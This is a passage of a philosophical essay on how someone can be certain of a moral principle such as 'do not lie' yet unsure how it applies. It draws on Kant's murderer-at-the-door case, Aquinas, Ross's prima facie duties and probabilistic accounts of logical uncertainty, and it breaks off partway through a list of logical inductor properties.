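# Certainty about principles and uncertainty about how they apply

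## Principles, cases and the kinds of doubt between them

Someone who accepts a moral principle such as "do not lie" can still be in doubt about it in two ways. She may wonder whether lying is really wrong. Or she may be sure that it is wrong but not know whether what she is about to say would be a lie, or whether this is an occasion on which honesty has to give way. Ethics and decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty) both deal with such doubts. It is an open question whether anyone can doubt how a principle applies without also doubting the principle to some extent, and, if she can, whether that is the more rational state.

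An old case illustrates these doubts. A woman holds that one must not lie. She has hidden a man who fled into her house from someone who means to kill him. The pursuer comes in and asks whether the man is there. The case is famous because of Kant (1797), who answered in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* that she must tell the truth. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, traces it to the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon, and by Kant's day it was a stock example in academic debates. Kant took it up only because the French writer Benjamin Constant had accused him, in Timmermann's view without warrant, of holding that such a lie would be a crime.

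The householder can't safely keep quiet. In Constant's version, Timmermann explains, the pursuer threatens to kill her as well unless she says yes or no. Even without the threat, silence might give the man away, since a householder with nobody to hide would say no.

### Principles as functions

A *principle* is a general standard that, given the facts of a case, determines what to do or what counts for or against doing it. The *verdict* is the all-things-considered judgement of what to do in that case, and *application* is the step from the principle and the case to the verdict. A principle can be pictured as a mathematical function that takes a description *x* of the case and returns *P*(*x*). For what Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, calls an overall principle, such as "Never lie", *P*(*x*) is itself a verdict. For a contributory principle, such as "That it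 would be a lie always counts against saying it", *P*(*x*) is only a reason for or against the act and leaves the verdict open. W. D. Ross's prima facie duties have this form.

A moral principle picks out the features that matter and explains the verdict by them, which not every function from descriptions to verdicts does. If two acts can never differ morally without differing in some other respect, then some function maps complete descriptions of acts and their worlds to right and wrong. But a complete description, as Väyrynen points out, would include even the fact that the act took place east of Hollywood, and it might be too complex for a human to think.

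*Credence* is degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) assign credences to moral theories as well as to ordinary facts, though they add that the exact values don't matter. Suppose the householder is certain of *P* and unsure only which case she is in. Then her credence that lying is permissible is the sum of her credences in those descriptions *x* for which *P*(*x*) is "permissible". If her principle permits lying only to murderers, and her credence that the stranger is a murderer is 0.7, then her credence that she may lie is 0.7.

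In this picture, doubt can only be about the input *x* or the function *P*. Several ordinary doubts do not clearly fit either category.

### Five doubts about one answer

She may be unsure of the facts. The stranger might be a constable or a frightened brother rather than a murderer. The hidden man might have left the house. Kant imagined him slipping out unobserved, so that the lie leads the murderer to him. The pursuer might also not believe her. Timmermann quotes the theologian Johann David Michaelis, who defended truthfulness a little before Kant, advising her to tell the truth because the man will take it for a lie. All of this is *descriptive uncertainty*, doubt about non-moral facts such as what an act will cause, and none of it need cast doubt on her principle.

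Now suppose the pursuer does not insist on a yes or no. She says nothing and goes on laying the table for one, hoping he will conclude that she is alone. She knows exactly what she did and why, so the doubt is about *classification*, or whether what she did counts as a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. Laying a table is not a statement, so on that definition she has not lied. But silence can count as a statement where a convention makes it one. In the Californian case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand counted as a negative answer, and as perjury. Other writers define lying broadly enough to include any withholding of information with intent to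 deceive.

Speech is not much easier. If she says "I saw him at the market this morning", she misleads the pursuer without asserting anything false. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, reports that experts disagree about where misleading ends and lying begins, and suggests that lying may have fuzzy boundaries. One source of fuzziness is the speaker's confidence. Suppose she tells the pursuer "he isn't here" when she is only 60% sure that he is there. If a lie requires her to think the statement probably false, and "probably" means 75%, she has not lied. She has lied on the criterion Marsili prefers, which requires only that she be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

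A doubt of this kind can be partly moral even when it looks purely verbal. One can wonder, without doubting the rule "no vehicles in the park", whether it covers a war memorial in the form of a Jeep, an example Väyrynen borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. But the householder probably does not care how dictionaries use the word "lie". She wants to know which silences are lies in the sense in which lying is wrong, and that is at least partly a moral question. Kant's theory of why lying is wrong, for example, helped to decide what he counted as a lie. In the 1770s, Timmermann notes, Kant held that lying was wrong because it broke a tacit contract for the exchange of information, which left room for untruthful assertions that were not lies.

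A doubt about *weight* arises if she accepts a second principle, that one must protect a life when one can. She is sure that honesty and the man's life both count, but cannot tell which outweighs the other. Anyone who holds "never lie" as an overall principle has no such doubt, because nothing can outweigh it. MacAskill and colleagues open their book with a similar example. Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant empirical facts, but she does not know whether she must give the money, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

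They class this as moral uncertainty, yet Alice need not doubt that she has obligations to strangers. Whether her doubt is about the principle or its application depends on whether the weights are part of the principle. If they are, "honesty counts this much" and "honesty counts twice as much" are different principles, and someone who wavers between them is unsure which is right. If a principle specifies only what counts and whether it counts for or against an act, doubt about the weights is doubt about how to apply it.

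A householder with only one principle and all the facts can still be unsure what the principle implies, which is a doubt about *derivation*. Kant argued that anyone who lies, however kindly, does what he can to make people stop believing declarations in general, and so to rob contracts of their force, which wrongs mankind. Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically". Somebody might accept Kant's premise that one must not undermine the basis of contract, know everything about the stranger, and still be unsure whether the conclusion follows. Similarly, a person can understand what a prime number is and be unable to tell whether a particular thirty-digit number is prime. Utilitarians face a similar doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they generally treat the principle of utility as a standard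 that explains why acts are right, and leave everyday guidance to simpler maxims. Much of their difficulty is factual, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, but some of it would remain for an agent who could foresee them and had to add them up.

Finally, she may doubt *the principle itself*. Constant proposed a narrower principle, that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. If she gives this principle a credence of 0.4 and "do not lie" a credence of 0.6, she has *moral uncertainty*, which is doubt about what is right or valuable that would remain even if she knew every non-moral fact.

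Doubts about the facts are easy to classify as non-moral, and so are doubts about the principle as moral. The status of doubts about classification, weight and derivation, which fall between the two, is disputed. They seem to fit the definition of moral doubt, since each can persist even when someone knows everything that has happened and will happen. (Derivation is arguable, because what follows from what might count as a non-moral fact.) But the householder can have any of these doubts and still be certain of the sentence "do not lie". One reply is that a person who cannot say whether a silence breaks her rule, or what outweighs it, is certain of the rule's wording more than of a principle.

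*Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong post by Kaj Sotala, instead classifies moral uncertainty by what would resolve it. *Descriptive* moral uncertainty, which differs from descriptive uncertainty as used above, is doubt about what one's own values are, given that people have no conscious access to the mental machinery behind them. Resolving it would require some way to extract that machinery or reproduce its results. *Epistemic* moral uncertainty is doubt about whether one would revise one's values if one knew more, and learning more about the world would resolve it. *Intrinsic* moral uncertainty is a conflict between value systems, such as between loyalty to a friend and the common good. Sotala describes it as a power struggle between parts of the mind, which ends when something shifts the balance between them.

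Under this scheme, the householder torn between honesty and her guest has an intrinsic doubt, whether she asks how much each principle weighs or which one is right. If she is unsure what she means by "lie", her doubt is descriptive. Sotala suspected that his categories did not divide the subject very well. One commenter could not tell whether ordinary doubt about which moral theory is true would be epistemic or intrinsic. Another suggested that "intrinsic" conflicts are often just unfinished computation, which would make them doubts about derivation. *Value uncertainty*, a later post that draws on Sotala's work, has four overlapping types instead of three.

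### Where the doubt belongs

Constant thought that when a true principle seems not to fit a case, we do not yet know the "middle principle" that connects the two. His example was the principle that laws bind only those who have helped to make them. In a very small society, everyone can take part directly. In a large one, the principle seems impossible to apply until somebody adds the middle principle that people may take part through representatives. Constant blamed the earlier failure on the lawgiver's ignorance rather than on the principle. Kant called Constant's remark sound, but added that middle principles can only define more closely how a principle applies to actual cases, and can never make exceptions to it.

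This is an early form of what can be called the *application view*, which holds that a rational agent's doubts should concern how her principles apply, not the principles themselves. Kant's treatment of this case does not fit the view well, because he thought the case left no room for either kind of doubt. He wrote that a man who asks permission to consider possible exceptions before promising to speak the truth is already a potential liar. Under the application view, the householder may be as unsure as she likes about what to say to the pursuer, provided that her doubt is about what "do not lie" requires of her.

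On the rival view, an agent should believe principles only as far as the arguments support them, which will often be short of certainty. MacAskill and colleagues take this approach. Their decision-maker has some credence in each of several moral theories, where a "theory" may be a whole system such as utilitarianism or a position on a single question, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. This broad definition lets them count Alice's doubt about weight as moral uncertainty without first deciding whether weights belong to principles.

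The same fact can be evidence for different things on the two views. Suppose the householder learns that several people whose judgement she trusts would lie to the pursuer without hesitation. On the rival view, this is some evidence that "do not lie" is false. On the application view, it can only be evidence about what the principle requires, so she should ask those people how they understand honesty and what they think it is for.

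It also affects when to hedge, that is, when to weigh the size of a possible wrong as well as its probability. *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman, 2015) describes an agent who is 90% confident that an act is slightly good and 10% confident that it is very bad. If he ought to maximise expected moral value, he should refrain. By the same reasoning, a householder should lie if he is 90% sure that telling the truth is slightly better and 10% sure that it would be a terrible betrayal.

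Philosophers dispute whether she should reason like that. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli examines the prospects for "moral uncertaintism", the view that we ought to treat moral doubt more or less as we treat factual doubt. Pamela Robinson uses the name "Excluders" for those who hold that only descriptive uncertainty matters to what we ought to do. According to an Excluder, the householder should take account of a 10% chance that the stranger is a murderer but disregard a 10% chance that saving a life outweighs honesty. Whether she should take account of a 10% chance that her silence is a lie depends, for the Excluder, entirely on how one classifies that doubt.

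The classification may also not be clean because, as Robinson discusses, a descriptive doubt can depend on a normative one. Suppose the pursuer has already questioned a neighbour, whom the householder trusts to do the right thing, whatever it is. What the neighbour told him is a matter of fact, but the householder's credence about it will depend on her credence about whether one ought to lie to murderers. Robinson argues that Excluders can escape this difficulty, even in stronger forms than their critics have so far given it.

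The two views also differ on what a surprising case shows. Suppose the householder has never met a lie she thought permissible, but then sees the pursuer's sword and becomes convinced that she must tell one. On the rival view, her conviction counts against the principle, and her credence in it should drop, perhaps a lot. On the application view, the principle stands and she has learned something about what it requires. She may conclude that she never owed the truth to a man like this or, as some would put it, that her real rule never covered him, however she would have stated it.

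This makes some sense, because a moment of terror is a poor time to revise one's ethics. But if she may treat every awkward verdict as a discovery about how the principle applies, no verdict can ever count as evidence that she was wrong about the principle itself, and it becomes hard to say what she is certain of. Constant and Kant had the same problem earlier. Both held that one must never abandon a true principle, but they disagreed about whether Constant had done so.

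## Sure principles and doubtful verdicts in Aquinas and Ross

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas explained how people can be sure of a general principle and still be wrong about what follows from it. W. D. Ross reached a similar position in 1930 by a different argument. These are the classic statements of the application view, though neither man used that name. They disagree about what happens to a principle when following it would be wrong in a particular case.

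### Why detailed precepts fail

Aquinas, in *The Natural Law*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, held that the basic precepts of morality are to practical reasoning what axioms are to proof. The first is that good ought to be done and pursued, and evil avoided. Reason makes this more specific by recognising as goods the things people are naturally inclined towards, such as staying alive, bringing up children, knowing the truth about God and living in society. These precepts need no proof, because anyone who understands their terms can see that they are true, just as anyone who understands "whole" and "part" can see that a whole is greater than its part.

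Aquinas thought that in matters of action, where things could have been otherwise, a principle can hold for everyone while the conclusions drawn from it have exceptions. In geometry, the theorems are as true as the axioms. The angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, whether or not a given person has learned this. In action, it is true for everyone that one ought to act in accordance with reason, and it follows, as a sort of conclusion, that one ought to return goods left in one's keeping. That is right in most cases, but if the owner is seeking to harm one's country, returning them may do damage and so be unreasonable.

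Aquinas added that the rule fails more often as it becomes more detailed. He was thinking of details about *how* to return the goods, with such-and-such precautions or in such-and-such a manner. Each added requirement is another thing that can be wrong for the case. If each requirement is right in 95% of cases, independently of the others, a rule with three requirements is right in every respect about 86% of the time, and a rule with ten only about 60%. Qualifications that limit when the rule applies have the opposite effect. "Return deposits unless the owner is plotting against your country" applies to fewer cases than the plain rule and has fewer exceptions.

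Aquinas distinguished this failure from a failure of knowledge. People may not know a correct detailed precept because passion or bad habits have corrupted their judgement. His example is Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong in banditry. Passion can also stop someone from applying a universal principle to a particular act, although Aquinas thought the principle itself could never be wholly erased from the heart.

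So the rule that the man with the deposit would naturally state, "return what people entrust to you", is wrong for his case, and his problem is not merely ignorance of what a sound rule requires. He can be certain that he ought to act in accordance with reason, but this hardly helps him decide what to do with a cache of weapons. The householder with the hidden guest could likewise be certain that evil ought to be avoided and still not know whether to lie. The application view is easy to defend for principles this general. It would be more interesting if it held for the principles people actually consult, such as "do not steal".

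Aquinas answered some of those cases differently. God had commanded the Israelites to carry off vases they had borrowed from the Egyptians, which seemed to show that the law against theft could change. Aquinas replied that theft means taking something against its owner's will, and that God owns the universe. The Israelites therefore did not steal, so their act was not an exception to the rule.

### Ross's prima facie duties

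In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, the principles that Ross (1930) regarded as certain have more content. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and on the way could help the victims of an accident. Ross thought that the person should break the promise but still has a prima facie duty to keep it. An act is a *prima facie duty* if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the phrase because he meant an objective fact about one aspect of the situation, and the phrase wrongly suggests a type of duty or a mere appearance.

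He suggested seven types, without claiming that the list was complete or final:

- *Fidelity*: keeping promises, including the implicit undertaking not to lie that people give by entering into conversation.
- *Reparation*: making up for one's own wrongful acts.
- *Gratitude*: returning the services that others have done one.
- *Justice*: upsetting or preventing a distribution of happiness that does not match people's merits.
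- *Beneficence*: improving the virtue, intelligence or pleasure of others.
- *Self-improvement*: improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
- *Non-maleficence*: not injuring others, which Ross thought more stringent than beneficence.

Ross held that it is self-evident, in the way a mathematical axiom is, that these kinds of act are prima facie right. He meant that a mature person who gives the proposition enough attention sees its truth without proof or further evidence, not that it is obvious to children or at first sight.

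Ross thought that verdicts have none of this certainty. A statement is certain only if it is self-evident or follows validly from self-evident premises, and a verdict meets neither condition. It is not self-evident because acts have some features that count for them and others that count against them, and nobody can be sure of having found them all. Almost any act will eventually help or harm many people whom the agent knows nothing about. Nor can she deduce the verdict, because even if she knew how far an act would benefit her benefactors and disadvantage others, no principle would let her conclude that it was right on the whole. Ross compared this to judging a poem, since nobody works out how beautiful a poem is by reasoning from its separate beauties and defects.

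According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross held that there are no general rules for estimating how stringent prima facie duties are relative to one another. Borrowing a phrase from Aristotle, he said the decision "rests with perception". He was willing to call the right act a fortunate act, but he thought people were more likely to do it if they reflected than if they acted on a whim.

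Like Aquinas, Ross compared ethics with geometry to explain why principles can be certain when verdicts are doubtful, but he drew the comparison differently. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, and none of its other features tends to make them unequal. An act, however, can have some features that tend to make it right and others that tend to make it wrong. Ross's principles still never fail, unlike Aquinas's precept about deposits, because they only contribute to a verdict, so the promise to the friend counts even when the accident outweighs it.

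### The hidden guest

Ross thought one may lie to a would-be murderer who asks where one's friend is. His list of duties doesn't include a separate duty not to lie. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he derived the wrongness of lying from the duties to keep promises and not to injure others, because a liar breaks an implicit undertaking to give her real opinion and injures the person she deceives. But this lie may save the friend's life. If one promised to shelter him, or owes him something for a past kindness, fidelity or gratitude also counts in favour of lying.

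Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, treats prima facie duties as moral reasons with strengths and turns Ross's view into a formula. The right act is the one for which the total strength of the reasons in favour, minus the total strength of the reasons against, is greatest. Suppose that the householder can only lie or tell the truth, and that the guest's life has strength *l*, the undertaking to the pursuer *u*, and the injury to him *i*. If nothing else matters, she should lie when *l* is greater than *u* + *i*. Ross's principles make her certain that all three strengths are above zero, but she has to look at the case to judge whether *l* is greater than *u* + *i*.

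She may also doubt which duties the case raises. If telling the pursuer where the guest is counts as injuring the guest, and not just as failing to save him, the more stringent duty applies. It is also unclear whether she has given a man with a sword any undertaking. Ross described a rich miser who posed as a pauper to get a promise of money, and said that the miser's lie made the promise void. One could argue that the pursuer's threats likewise void any undertaking to him. Ross was certain that promises bind, but he admitted that it is not easy to determine exactly what a promise is.

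W. A. Pickard-Cambridge challenged Ross on this in the 1930s. As an ideal utilitarian, Pickard-Cambridge held that the right act is the one that produces the most good, but that pleasure is not the only good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his cases, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock, but Peter falls ill and will never be able to use the violin again. Anne promises to pay a poor man $100 in six months, but after three months he wins the lottery. It seems that Chuck need not fit the string and Anne need not pay, despite their promises. Ross answered that Chuck and Peter had both assumed the promise would lapse in such circumstances, and that Anne had promised to pay a *poor* man.

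Ross kept the principle by reinterpreting the promise, much as Aquinas kept the law against theft by denying that the Israelites stole. The utilitarian can reply that people interpret promises this way because no good would come of keeping them. If so, Ross needs the utilitarian's principle to apply his own, and his doubts in such cases may not be only about application.

### Disputes about the list

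Thoughtful people disagree about Ross's list. Ideal utilitarians such as G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall recognised only one basic duty, to produce the most good. David Phillips, who is sympathetic to Ross, would drop non-maleficence. Others would make truthfulness a duty in its own right, as Richard Price did in the eighteenth century. The householder would then have a reason not to lie to the pursuer even if she had given him no undertaking and the lie did him no injury.

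According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross reduced his own list of seven duties to five by treating justice and self-improvement as part of beneficence. He first presented justice as a separate duty, a few pages later as one of the goods that beneficence promotes, and later in the same chapter apparently as a duty again.

One of Ross's replies to disagreement was that a self-evident truth need not be evident to everybody. If readers did not see that a promise creates a moral claim, he said, he could not prove it to them and could only ask them to reflect again. In his later book *Foundations of Ethics*, he attributed most moral disagreement to people's different circumstances and factual beliefs, which lead them to different middle principles. Constant had also located the fault in middle principles. But Ross conceded that people also disagree about how stringent the basic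 duties are and which goods are worth more, and he could not explain that disagreement away.

Ross's replies work better for some claims than for others. Ideal utilitarians agree with him that promises matter, but only because of the good that comes of keeping them. Ross tested this view by imagining two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping or breaking it can have no effect on general trust. Ross thought that the promise would still bind, and that anyone who disagreed had probably not reflected on what a promise is. That explanation is hard to accept for Moore or Rashdall, who had spent their careers on such questions.

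Ross also reported that he had genuinely tried to give up his conviction and could not, but that is mainly evidence of how firmly he held it. In *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing*, a survey of British moral philosophy in Ross's period, Hurka says Moore thought that other people's dissent should lessen one's confidence in a proposition. Hurka argues that the school in general accepted this sort of test. By that test, Ross could be nearly certain that promises count for something, but he should have been less sure that they count independently of their effects.

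### Whether weights belong to principles

The objection from weights is more serious, since it applies even to people who agree on the whole list. Suppose two householders accept all seven duties, but one thinks that saving a single life is more than enough to justify a lie, and the other thinks it would take ten lives. They will reach opposite verdicts in many cases, even when they agree on every fact. It would be odd to say that they share their principles and differ only in applying them. Olsen's formula without the strengths is like a tax form with the rates left blank, which two countries could both use while having very different tax laws.

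Ross could reply that duties have no fixed weights, since the strength of a promise varies with the case. He thought a promise to visit a sick friend more binding than one to go to the theatre, an explicit promise more binding than a casual one, and a recent promise more binding than an old one. If strength depends on so many particulars, there may be no general truth about weights for the two householders to disagree about, and they may just see each case differently. John Rawls complained that without some reasonable way of weighing its principles against one another, a theory like this is only "half a conception". Ross preferred an incomplete theory to a false one, and said that it is more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple.

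But his remarks about sick friends and theatres are general claims about weight, and he made others that are more important. He held that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence, and that fidelity outweighs a slight gain in good. If keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for B, other things being equal, Ross thought one should keep the promise, and that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. Someone who doubts this doubts whether fidelity is as important as Ross thought, rather than how a principle of fidelity applies. At least some facts about weight therefore belong to his principles, and he did not claim that all of these were self-evident.

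After applying every general truth about the weights of duties, an agent must still compare the duties in the particular case. Hurka asks whether the indeterminacy in this comparison lies in morality itself or only in people's knowledge of it. Ross seems to have believed that there is always a definite truth about how good one thing is compared with another, and Hurka finds it hard to see how Ross could have denied the same about duty. If the same is true of duty, a complete description of a case presumably fixes the strength of each duty in it, and an agent who doubts a duty's weight is unsure about something definite.

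This doesn't mean the householder is unsure of a principle, since a rule that needs complete descriptions may, as Väyrynen pointed out, be too complex for anyone to think. It seems best to treat the weights that can be stated in general terms as part of the agent's principles, and to exclude the rest. If the householder wonders whether a life normally outweighs a lie, she is unsure of her principles. If she is sure that it does, but can't tell whether a small chance of saving this man justifies deceiving a frightened brother who may mean no harm, she is unsure how to apply them.

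This supports the application view less than it might seem to. The second doubt could persist even if she knew every non-moral fact, including the exact size of the chance, so it is still moral uncertainty on the usual definition. Ross's agent can be certain of every principle she could state and still be morally uncertain about almost everything she does.

### Principles learned from cases

Ross thought that people discover moral principles through particular acts. A child finds that two matches and two matches make four matches, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually sees that it is the nature of two and two to make four. Similarly, people first see that keeping this promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another one is, and eventually that keeping any promise is prima facie right by its nature. But if principles come from cases, and verdicts about cases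 are never certain, Ross has to explain how the principles can be certain.

Ross answered that a person makes two judgements in a single case. One is that the act is prima facie right because it keeps a promise. The other, the verdict, is that it is right all things considered. Only the first is self-evident, and only the first leads to the principle. Hurka calls this a small step, because seeing that *this* act tends to be right because it keeps a promise already implies that any other act of promise-keeping would too. Ross did not need a long run of reliable verdicts, because he was not generalising from a sample, as one does in concluding that all swans are white.

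This removes the appearance of circularity, but it does not establish that judgements about one aspect of an act are always more certain than judgements about the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who, on the way to an appointment with a student, passes a child drowning in a pond whom only he can save. That he ought to save her seems at least as certain as any principle on Ross's list, and Ross sometimes conceded this sort of point.

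When the stakes are so unequal, there is no real doubt about which consideration weighs more, only about whether the act will have some unforeseen effect. That possibility troubled Ross because he thought the right act was the one an omniscient agent would see to be right. Many people would instead call an act right if the agent should think it best on the evidence. Ross considered this definition and rejected it as an "unsatisfactory compromise", but under it the teacher's ignorance of the distant future would be no reason to doubt the verdict.

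Ross's own method also relied on confident judgements about cases. He used the cases of the 1,001 units and the dying men to argue against utilitarianism, and he called the moral convictions of thoughtful people the data of ethics, to be given up only when they conflict with convictions that better survive reflection. He could say that these cases are simpler than real ones, because he had stipulated that nothing else about them matters. But then a verdict is doubtful because the case is complex, not merely because it is a verdict. A clear enough case could therefore count as evidence against a principle, which the application view was supposed to rule out.

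Ross's contemporaries disagreed about which judgements to trust. According to Hurka, Henry Sidgwick had most confidence in highly abstract principles, and Moore officially did too. Sidgwick thought an acceptable theory must give a definite verdict in every conceivable case. He believed competing principles made this impossible, so he accepted only one, maximising the good, and held that pleasure was the only good. Someone certain of that theory would have no doubts about how to weigh one duty against another, but many about what the consequences would be and how to add them up.

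E. F. Carritt and A. C. Ewing took the opposite view, that the most reliable judgements concern particular cases and that general principles are mere abstractions from them. Hurka places Ross, H. A. Prichard and C. D. Broad between the two views. If Carritt and Ewing were right, the application view has the order of confidence backwards, and an agent should revise her principles to fit her clearest verdicts. The case of the hidden guest supports their view, because one can easily be surer that the householder should lie than that lying breaks an implicit promise, which is half of Ross's explanation of why lying is wrong.

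## What probability theory allows

The application view describes someone who is certain of a principle but unsure of its verdict. A householder is in the opposite state if she is more confident that she should lie to the pursuer than she is in any principle that explains why. If her credences obey the laws of probability, she can be in that state only under certain conditions.

### What a certain agent can doubt

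Let *K* be a principle, *F* a statement of the facts of a case, and *V* a verdict that *K* and *F* together entail. Let Cr(*X*) be the agent's credence in *X*. If Cr(*K*) and Cr(*F*) are both 1, then Cr(*V*) is also 1, so she is certain of *V*.

1. The probability that at least one of *K* and *F* is false cannot be greater than the probability that *K* is false plus the probability that *F* is false. Both are 0, so Cr(*K* and *F*) = 1.
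2. *V* is true whenever *K* and *F* are both true, so *V* is at least as probable as the two together. Hence Cr(*V*) = 1.

The same steps give a limit for agents who are less than certain:

1 − Cr(*V*) ≤ (1 − Cr(*K*)) + (1 − Cr(*F*))

An agent's doubt about the verdict cannot exceed her doubts about the principle and the facts added together. If her credence is 0.95 in the principle and 0.9 in the facts, her credence in the verdict must be at least 0.85. If she is certain of the principle and has credence 0.7 in the verdict, her credence in the facts can be at most 0.7.

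Suppose the householder is certain that one may lie if and only if the lie is needed to save a life. She has credence 0.7 that the stranger is a murderer and her guest is still in the house, 0.1 that he is a murderer but the guest has slipped away, and 0.2 that he is a constable. Her principle permits the lie only in the first case, so her credence that she may lie is 0.7, and her uncertainty is entirely about the facts. If she becomes certain that the stranger is a murderer and the guest is still in the house, her credence that she may lie must rise to 1. If it rises only to 0.9, either her credences are incoherent or she was never certain of the principle.

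An agent who is certain of all of Ross's principles can coherently remain unsure what to do, because those principles and the facts do not entail a verdict. The proof applies only to people whose principles do entail one, such as someone who holds "never lie" as an overall principle. Even she may be unsure whether a silence is a lie, if that is not among the facts she knows.

### Logical omniscience

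The second step of the proof requires that *K* and *F* entail *V*, but the agent need not have noticed that they do. Bayesians usually define coherence so that it requires *logical omniscience*, which means being certain of every logical truth and at least as confident in each consequence of a belief as in the belief itself.

Certainty about every logical truth is a great deal to ask of a reasoner. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be equally sure of both. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls it absurd to treat logical ignorance so differently from empirical ignorance. He says that not knowing the least prime above one million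 should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

The usual argument for the requirement concerns betting. Suppose the householder has credence 0.7 in the logical truth "if *K* and *F*, then *V*". She would consider 71 cents a good price at which to sell a bet that pays the buyer a dollar if the sentence is true. But she will lose 29 cents whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues report the philosopher Ellery Eells's reply that this standard is implausibly strong, since a bookmaker can win such money just by knowing some logic that his customer does not.

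Garrabrant and colleagues also describe a computer whose program is known. An observer can be unsure of its output because the input is unseen, or because the observer has not worked out what the program does with it. Thinking can remove only the second doubt, which they call *logical uncertainty*. If a principle is a function from cases to verdicts, then doubt about derivation is logical uncertainty about that function's output. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of doubt. An agent who is certain of a principle and of the facts, but has not yet worked out the verdict, counts as incoherent, although nearly everyone is in that state at some time.

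### Three ways to make room for it

Under the betting argument, an agent is irrational if she would lose in every possible world. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the relevant worlds are those that are *personally possible* for her, meaning that she has not yet ruled them out by experience, reasoning or any other means. Some of these worlds may be logically impossible. Pettigrew (2020) develops the proposal in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*. A student writing out a truth table for an unfamiliar formula has not ruled out the worlds in which it is false until she finishes the last row, and Pettigrew thinks it would be odd to call her irrational in the meantime.

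There are eight ways to assign truth and falsehood to three sentences *K*, *F* and *V*. A householder who is certain of *K* and *F* has ruled out all but two, one in which *V* is true and one in which it is false. If she has not yet seen that *V* follows from *K* and *F*, both are personally possible for her, and she may have any credence in *V* from 0 to 1. When she sees that it follows, only the assignment in which *V* is true is left, and her credence in *V* must be 1.

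Sinan Dogramaci objected that norms of this kind are empty, because for any proposition, there might be somebody who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that each person must still be certain of whatever is true in all the possible worlds she has not ruled out, even if there is no proposition that everyone must be certain of. A householder who worked through the derivation yesterday, and remembers it, cannot rationally have a credence of 0.7 today. Pettigrew also allows that people sometimes deserve criticism for not having thought longer, and he still requires logical omniscience of ideal agents, who have unlimited memory and computing power. If he is right, an ideal agent with a complete principle could be unsure of a verdict only because she was unsure of the facts, so any version of the application view that allows doubts about derivation has to be about limited agents.

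Garber's solution, published in 1983, keeps coherence but changes the language. He was trying to explain how Einstein could become more confident of general relativity on finding that it accounted for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The irregularity was already certain, so it could not have raised anyone's credence in the theory. Garber's answer was that Einstein had learned that the theory *entailed* the irregularity. To represent this kind of learning, Garber treats "*A* entails *B*" as a simple sentence with no internal structure, just like *A* and *B*, so coherence doesn't require any particular credence in it. He compares the result to a hand-held calculator for one problem, as opposed to a scientific robot that can reason about everything.

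He adds one condition, so that the sentence behaves like a claim about entailment:

Cr(*A* and *B* and "*A* entails *B*") = Cr(*A* and "*A* entails *B*")

This is a probabilistic form of the rule that one may infer *B* from *A* and "*A* entails *B*". Garber proved that it still lets an agent have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every sentence of the form "*A* entails *B*", except where *A* is a tautology and *B* a contradiction.

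Let *A* be "*K* and *F*", and suppose the householder is certain of *A*. If her credence that *A* entails *V* is 0.6, Garber's condition makes her credence in *V* at least 0.6. If she is also sure that her principle settles the case one way or the other, her credence that *A* entails "not *V*" is 0.4, so her credence in *V* is at most 0.6. Her credence in *V* is therefore exactly 0.6 even though she is certain of both the principle and the facts, which the closure proof seemed to rule out.

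The drawback is that Garber's model contains only the letter *K*, not its meaning. He says the meaning is not lost, because the agent uses it outside the model when she sets her initial credences. But the model cannot distinguish someone who understands her principle and has not finished reasoning about it from someone who is certain of a sentence she barely understands. We therefore cannot use Garber's mathematics to answer the objection that someone unsure what follows from her rule is certain only of its wording.

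Hacking and Garber say which credences an agent may have at a given moment. Garrabrant and colleagues focus more on how her credences should change as she keeps thinking. They treat credences as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs one theorem after another. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears, every share he buys earns him 50 cents, and his profits grow without limit although he never risked more than a fixed sum. A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader can exploit in this way if he must choose his trades by a reasonably fast method (one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of days).

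Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy this criterion, and that several other properties follow:

- The price of every sentence settles down in the long run, at 1 if the sentence is provable and at 0 if it is refutable.
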